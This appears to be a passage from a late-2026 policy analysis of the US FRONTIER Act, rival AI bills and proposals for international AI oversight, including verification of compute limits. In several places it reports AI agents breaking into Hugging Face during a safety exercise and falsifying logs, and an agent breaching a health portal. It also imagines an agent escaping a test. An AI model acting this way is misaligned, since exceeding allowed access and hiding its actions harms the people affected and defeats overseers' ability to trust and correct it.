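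The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The oversight body changed a great deal between the two versions.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | CAISI, under a director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who appoints its head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Money authorised | $100 million a year for three years | None |
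| Special pay for technical experts | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Those on how companies build AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The July bill creates the new office in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license the auditors and review developers' incident reports. The bill never mentions CAISI. Its fees could cover only a small part of the work, and it doesn't let the office pay experts more than normal government salaries. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", though it expects the sponsors to add some funding later. Even if the bill had authorised funding, Congress would still have had to vote the money separately.

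Committee jurisdiction may explain why CAISI disappeared. The Science Committee oversees the agency that houses the centre, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee and second to Science. A separate bipartisan bill would still put CAISI into law. If both bills passed, the Commerce Department could end up with a regulator that has few experts, alongside an expert centre without regulatory power. By Lewis's measures, the new office would also have little protection from the president, because its head would have no fixed term and its budget would go through the normal review.

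### What the July bill would do

Trahan and Obernolte made the auditing duties depend on a developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three levels. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents, such as losing control of a model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and get a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending must let a licensed private verifier assess its risks continuously.

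Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of verifier, argues that competing private organisations can update their tests faster than a legislature can update a law. They could also help with a shortage of experts in government. However, a verifier might go easy on the developer that hires it. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly outside report on the verifiers' independence. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it checked turned out to be unsafe and it had not raised the problem. But the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it means that a careless verifier could lose its licence and still rarely have to compensate anyone.

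The strongest power in the bill is the emergency order, which has no close equivalent in the state laws. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

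But nobody else in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. A secretary who mainly wants American companies to stay ahead might never use the power, just as an unwilling director stopped most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public enforcement. Developers can fairly reply that a company needs to know which official can shut down its product, and that several agencies with overlapping powers could make contradictory demands.

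A rival bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Lieu introduced it on the same day, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach that prompted the bill began during a test of an unreleased model.

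Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a much stronger body. A National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies worth less than $1 billion, Congress would have to approve larger ones, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to put a union representative on their boards. Charter fees would fund the authority. The plan is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company". The plan would also bar chartered companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, which would give the richest AI firms a strong reason to fight it.

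### Gaps in the preemption clause

The narrower preemption clause in the July bill won over at least one opponent. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because it considered the clause too broad. After the sponsors limited the clause to catastrophic risk and left state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection alone, the group called the bill the best proposal so far. This account comes from *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by Trahan's office, which has an interest in publicizing the change, but the group did change its position in public.

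Safety groups were also enthusiastic. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, another release from Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it looked hard to pass. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

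AVERI's request points to a commitment problem. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so it would override the state laws as soon as it was enacted, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and get their first audits. If the new office were late with its rules, or a hostile administration never wrote them, states would have given up their laws for little in return.

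The clause on incident reports seems broader than the federal duty that replaces state requirements. It stops states from requiring any AI developer to report safety incidents, but the federal duty covers only companies above 10²⁶ operations. A developer below that threshold might then not have to report incidents to anyone.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet it requires the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient training methods, which would let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power and so would be a reason to lower the threshold.

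### The midterms and the move to a floor

Both sides put money into the election. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures cover only the opening sums for the campaign.

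The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These results don't show how many races the committees' money decided. But a federal law that overrides stricter state ones clearly became less likely, even though the side that wanted one had started with about five times as much money as its opponents. This is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that contributions did little to predict who won. The money may still have made some legislators more cautious about voting for strict rules.

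On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the bill to floor preemption, under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

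Trahan's bargaining position has improved since June, when her party was in the minority and needed a Republican partner to pass anything. Obernolte now needs the Democrats. Other Democrats also want federal standards to be a floor. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, has said he would reject a bill that treats them as a ceiling.

President Trump can still veto the resulting bill. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a federal floor would leave states free to add burdens. There may be no version that both the new House and the president would accept,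 the same problem that caused the International Trade Organization to fail.

A developer's support may depend on whether the bill sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose the developer spends $10 million a year complying with each of three state laws, and the federal rules would cost it $20 million.

| Federal law | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $30 million |
| Ceiling | $20 million |
| Floor, all three states stricter | $50 million |
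| Floor set at the strictest state's level, costing $25 million | $25 million |

Developers gain from the ceiling and lose from the first kind of floor. They gain a little from the second kind, as long as no state then passes something stricter. Butler has suggested roughly this second kind, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections. It would give developers most of the uniformity they want without removing anyone's protections, but they would have to accept strict rules everywhere and trust the states not to go further.

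### Conflicting rules and slow legislatures

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, makes the main industry case for one set of rules. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that states may define AI products differently and that the cost of keeping up with their laws falls hardest on small companies, some of which may leave states where compliance is too difficult. His argument has some merit, since a developer that has the same accident in California and New York must report it to a California office within 15 days and to a New York office within 72 hours.

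His clearest example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. These requirements do conflict, but the example does not help the case for the FRONTIER Act, because the July bill expressly leaves child-safety laws to the states. The bill would also do little for small companies, which rarely train models above 10²⁶ operations.

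CCIA has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the summary of the July bill names only three as targets, so it is weak support for this bill.

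The states' best argument is that they can act faster than Congress. California had a frontier AI law in force by January 2026, and Congress still has not passed one. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze proposed in the June draft. The July bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects, but its summary mentions no expiry date, so the preemption could last much longer. States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. But Colorado and Utah show that a state that moves quickly can also retreat quickly under federal pressure.

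### What each group might accept

Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way, but it would also block the core of his own Utah proposal. Schruers says the aim is a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". He did not reject audits, but he wants lawmakers to define first what an audit would measure, preferably with help from established standards bodies. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

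Developers want different things from legislation. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law that goes well beyond the July bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its proposals, which include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei says Anthropic already does many of these things. If so, it has the same motive DuPont had, because a law would impose on its competitors costs that it already bears. Anthropic may also believe the risks are serious, which would lead it to support the same law.

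Some legislators would not accept that deal. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and Casar responded to Amodei's outline by calling for the ban. In their view, an oversight body that licenses or slows such systems would still allow what should be banned.

Unions have said more about what they oppose than about what they would trade. Worker advocates argue that preemption takes away tools states are already using. The union board seats in Jayapal's framework are one guess at what might win labour's support. A sponsor could offer them without weakening safety inspections, but they would increase companies' opposition.

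Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee but lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Committee leaders can argue that they know their subjects and a temporary panel would not. Still, a new body covering security, consumer protection and research would need all of them to agree, and each could ask for part of it, as the armed services did in 1947.

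One of these committee leaders may want a tighter statute than the July bill. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that she wants laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent" because agencies have withheld funds Congress told them to spend. Moe's theory predicts that legislators will want such detailed rules when they have to hand an agency to a president they distrust. These rules could protect an AI office from neglect, but they might make it slow to change its methods when the technology changes.

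At a debate in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some action but doubted it would be comprehensive. In the meantime, state laws stay in force, and Democrats will have full control of six more state governments in January. If those states pass frontier laws, developers will have more to gain from a federal standard and may accept stricter terms to get one.

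## Attempts to create an international AI oversight body

As of early December 2026, no international body can inspect an AI developer, license a model or order a company to stop training one. Governments have set up several forums for discussing AI and sharing information. Heads of government, researchers and one of the largest developers have proposed stronger oversight, but the US government opposes it.

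### What exists so far

The UN Secretary-General backed the idea of an AI agency in 2023. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted the following year, did not mention one. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The panel summarises research and does not tell governments what to do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology, and that its consensus rule risks producing the weakest text anyone will accept.

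Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes test models and compare methods, but China is not a member of the network and the institutes' budgets are small. Britain gave its institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in India. The declaration's main safety proposal is a voluntary, non-binding collection of shared testing tools and good practices (Business Standard, *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, 2026). By Barrett's reasoning about treaties, the large number of endorsements is probably a sign that the declaration required little of those who endorsed it.

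China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which its officials say could have its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, President Xi Jinping said in November 2025 that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". The offer should appeal to poorer countries, many of which care more about getting access to AI than regulating it, and the organisation would give China a large say in the rules.

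The United States has campaigned against new regulators. On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20 group of large economies endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text. The principles call for more research and easier adoption of new technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). They also urge countries to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies, according to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. A White House official had announced that aim the day before, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). China and Russia both signed. The principles are not binding, so China gave up little by signing them a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

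### A channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September, but the summit left technology competition and many other issues unresolved (for experts' reactions, see ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred term for AI being "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

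Recent incidents had given both governments a reason to want such a channel. In the Hugging Face breach, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Congress has not yet passed the bill that would create such a duty nationwide.

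A government will find some incidents much easier to admit than others. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. To use invented numbers, the United States would lose 100 points if China mistook the accident for a deliberate attack. Admitting the accident would prevent that mistake, but the United States would lose 5 points through embarrassment and exposed secrets. It should admit the accident if it thinks the chance that China would otherwise make the mistake is above 5 per cent. But if staff catch the same agent before it leaves the laboratory, China has nothing to misread, and the United States does better by saying nothing. A channel for reporting incidents may therefore help to prevent a conflict while passing on few of the near misses that safety researchers most want to know about.

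Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models before their release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). A joint declaration with Russia's president on the same day promised talks on nuclear risks, but none of its four points was about AI (Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat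 cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026)).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both countries wary of any limit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution is a little more hopeful that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The IAEA grew this way, but only because both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to.

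### Calls for a new institution

On 21 September 2026, three days before the White House summit, leaders from outside the two AI superpowers published their own appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea are not on the list. Other leaders can still sign.

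The Call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model passes certain capability thresholds. The text gives this institution no power to stop a company, and it leaves open who would vote and who would pay.

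The signatories would get a voice in decisions that American and Chinese companies now make without them. They also want evaluation expertise to reach every region, and say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The burden would fall mostly on developers and the two governments that host them. At least five of the signatories (Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the European Union) had just endorsed the Carolina Principles as G20 members. The two texts do not quite contradict each other, since one is non-binding and the other only proposes to explore an idea, but a government that could sign both within three weeks had probably committed itself to little in either.

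In May 2026, OpenAI had expressed support for a body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The reported outline has no voting rule or budget. Common benchmarks would subject OpenAI's Chinese competitors to the same tests it faced, which gives it a motive much like DuPont's in the ozone talks. OpenAI may also be worried about the risks. China would be subordinate to its main rival in such a body, so it would presumably want something substantial in return, such as access to advanced chips.

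### What inspectors could count

Many proposals take the IAEA as their model. In mid-2023 several academics, companies and states suggested an "IAEA for AI", as did the Pope and the UN Secretary-General. Robinson's 2025 proposal, summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), calls for the UN to convene such an agency and for the United States and China to begin negotiating at once, so that a first version could exist by 2028.

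*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), one of the fuller defences of such a body, answers the common objection that inspectors can count uranium but not software. A finished model is easy to copy and hide, but training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. If recent trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will be 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4, and each will draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce, which would make the sites hard to conceal.

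*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends the objection, arguing that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, but AI capabilities leave nothing comparable to measure. An agency that copied the IAEA's structure would therefore lack the evidence that makes the IAEA's inspections credible.

Both arguments are right, but they apply to different kinds of rule. Inspectors could do a reasonable job of checking a limit on the number of chips or the amount of computing used in training, because both depend on physical equipment. A rule against models that can design a pathogen would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to test the model, and a developer might not show them the version it used. Limits on chips or computing have a different weakness, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets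 rougher as training methods improve.

Countries would also have to agree on who runs the agency. If it copied the IAEA, it would reserve board seats for the most technologically advanced countries and charge every member dues. The United States and China would be sure of permanent seats, and most other countries would compete for the rest. Middle powers might accept this if membership came with access to models or computing power, as IAEA membership once came with promises of reactors. That would revive the problem with Atoms for Peace, because the help could spread a dangerous capability. Developers would have a single set of rules, but would have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

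A less intrusive plan by Trager and colleagues (2023) would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. An international organisation would check whether each country regulated its own developers properly, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national safety authorities. Members could then refuse AI products from countries that failed. Most inspections would be left to domestic officials, whom governments accept more readily than foreign inspectors but who might be lenient with a national champion.

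Some writers would rather not create a single agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the view that states are unlikely to ratify treaties soon and should coordinate through existing institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that would combine functions from several models, including the IAEA and the UN's climate panel. With several bodies, one refusal could not stop the whole effort, but a government that disliked one body's rules could turn to another.

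### A halt governed by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes much further than any of these plans. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI substantially smarter than humans at everything would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. The draft agreement would halt progress towards such AI until researchers could show it was safe, which might take decades.

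An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to approve new council decisions, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that did the daily work. The council would appoint that body's director to a four-year term but could dismiss the director at any time. Council members would fund the regular budget in shares they set.

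The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act before Congress. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the draft's limit in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these rules, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

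At half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret attempt to pass the limit on a small cluster would be very slow. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, matching the capability of the four-year run would take about five months. The draft therefore also restricts research into training methods. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new idea is far easier to hide than a data centre.

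| Party | Would gain | Would lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A veto, and inspections in China | Its technological lead |
| China | A veto equal to America's | Its chance to overtake, and some secrecy |
| Middle powers | Permitted AI, protection from a race, no share of the regular budget | Any vote, unless the council admits them |
| Developers | Continued use of existing models | New frontier models and much of their research |

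The draft's voting rule seems to have a serious weakness. "Challenge inspections", which are special visits to places where a state suspects cheating, need the council's approval, and the council decides by consensus. The United States or China could apparently refuse an inspection of itself, a veto similar to the one the Soviet Union wanted in 1946. Each could still use satellites and spies, which the draft expressly protects, and routine monitoring of known chips would continue. But a country that doubted the other's honesty might have no remedy short of leaving.

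Scher and colleagues include the rest of the world because they think a pause by fewer countries would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore use an extreme form of Gruber's go-it-alone power, offering other states access to permitted AI, denying chips to those that stayed out, and using sanctions or stronger measures against any that tried to build the forbidden systems.

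They acknowledge that the scheme would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, create surveillance powers that a government could abuse, and cause losses in industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction near zero will think these drawbacks far too great, but someone who puts it at 10 per cent, as many of the experts they cite do, could reasonably accept them.

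### The objections in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him comparing the importance of AI to that of the Industrial Revolution and calling the United States the world leader.

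The best version of his case starts from that lead. Any limit on frontier models would restrict the leading country first, and if inspectors missed a Chinese project, the United States would have given up its advantage for nothing. American officials can also control their own companies without foreign help. The government already reviews the most powerful models before release and temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June over security concerns, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). But national control cannot do anything about a dangerous model trained in another country.

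Industry leaders at the G20 meeting disagreed about regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that governments should regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm and leave safety to the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the administration's hands-off approach, according to Eastland, but InfoCom reports that he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also raised the need for international standards and oversight. A developer can support both positions if it expects international rules to be lighter than those Congress would write, or to restrict its competitors more than itself.

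A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from Chinese users. Although this was propaganda, published in the week of the G20 meeting, the suspicion has some basis. The United States has spent years trying to keep advanced chips from China, and it tightened the restrictions again in the days before Trump flew to Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Many Chinese officials would see a cap on training as a way to keep China in second place. India made a similar complaint about nuclear safeguards in 1956.

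Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods. That would be a bigger obstacle for some designs than for others, since an inspector who checks what chips are doing may not need a copy of the model. Xi has repeatedly called for shared rules, so Beijing seems to object to a body led by the United States rather than to any such body.

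Middle powers worry instead that the two superpowers will settle matters between themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Germany or India could attend a council debate only if the council invited it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent, when advanced economies wrote most of the new rules and poorer countries had to accept them. The superpowers could reply that a council of 30 would take years to agree on anything. But a country that expects no say has less reason to report smuggled chips or turn away a company that wants to escape the rules.

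Even a president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it, which in the new Senate would take at least 11 Republican votes. The president could instead make the deal on executive authority, but a successor could drop it just as easily. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and other governments will consider that when deciding how much to rely on an American promise.

### Does it take a crisis?

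Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits will not fix this deadlock, and that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction too damaging. They argue that a crisis briefly weakens vetoes and concentrates authority. They don't want a disaster, and they warn that one would not guarantee progress unless governments had prepared for it.

They examine three earlier crises in detail and mention several others, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986.

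| Crisis | Existing institutions | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Conventions on early warning and emergency help |
| Financial crash, 2008 | G20, Financial Stability Forum | A stronger Financial Stability Board and new bank standards |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | UN norms from 2015 | Clearer norms on attacking hospitals |
| COVID-19, 2020 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Mostly separate national responses |

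The 2008 financial crash is the best case for the idea that a crisis can lead to international oversight, because every major economy lost money at once and understood roughly why. But the Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members, and the new standards for banks took effect only where countries wrote them into their own laws. Chernobyl produced binding treaties within months. These required governments to warn each other about accidents and created a way to ask for help, but they didn't let inspectors close an unsafe reactor. If an AI disaster had similar results, it would lead to a better version of the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have already agreed to.

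WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost an estimated $8 billion. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it produced very little international governance. COVID-19 is even harder to reconcile with their argument. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and perhaps several times as many, yet governments acted separately even though a global health body already existed. WHO members did adopt a pandemic agreement in 2025, but more than five years after the outbreak and without the United States.

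These cases show that a crisis can help, but not that it is necessary, because they leave out bodies that states created in quieter times, such as the IAEA. The claim that a crisis is necessary is also hard to test, since one could always say, as with delayed budget reforms, that the incidents so far were not bad enough. The breaches of 2026, for example, alarmed several governments, but in the same weeks the G20's ministers advised against new regulators.

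An AI crisis could easily divide governments as COVID-19 did, rather than prompt the kind of cooperation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. If it hurt only one of the two rivals, the other might see an opportunity. If nobody knew whether it was an attack or an accident, each government could blame the other, and inspections would become even harder to agree on.

The Chatham House paper's practical advice is sounder than its "only a crisis" argument. The paper recommends drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI institutes emergency powers, preparing ways to shut models down, and building private channels between governments. Poincaré's budget programme showed that a finished draft can be useful long after it is first rejected. Willing countries could begin most of this preparation now.

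### Starting with a few countries

The United States already leads one coalition of this kind, called Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Wilkinson and colleagues cite, argues that an alliance built on such exchanges of economic benefits may eventually prove stronger than one built on shared values.

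Leicht's argument suits current American politics. A president who rejects "globalist regulation" can still sign an agreement that protects American technology and suppliers, because it promises visible gains at home. The weakness is that Pax Silica deals with keeping technology secure, and its members have made no comparable promise to test their own models. They could add one later, but only with American support.

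The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal could also act without waiting for the United States. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in their markets, and they require an independent test that costs $200 million before it can sell a new model there. The developer would do better to pay for the test than to leave. But suppose the United States responds with tariffs that cost the group $15 billion a year, and the group values the tests at $5 billion. The group would then drop the requirement, and a developer that expected this could refuse the test. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the EU has already softened its approach to AI, partly because it fears an American backlash.

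A rule about sales would also miss models that a company uses only internally. To reach those models, a coalition would need some control over the chips that train them. The Netherlands, which signed the appeal, has the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in principle require the machines' buyers to accept monitoring of where the chips go, but this would endanger one of Europe's most valuable companies and anger the US and Chinese governments. It would therefore need firm promises of support from its partners first.

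Without that leverage, a small coalition can share incident reports, train evaluators and agree on common tests, but it cannot slow frontier AI development because its members do not build most of the frontier models. In Barrett's model, outsiders only free-ride on the members' efforts, whereas here a slowdown depends on the outsiders' own restraint.

The next test of these governments' resolve is the G20 leaders' meeting near Miami on 14 and 15 December (Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*). Ministers have sent the leaders the Carolina Principles for formal adoption, and Trump and Xi are likely to meet again there. South Africa, whose president signed the September appeal, has not received an invitation. The leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, who also signed the appeal, will have to decide whether to endorse the Principles' advice against new regulatory bodies.
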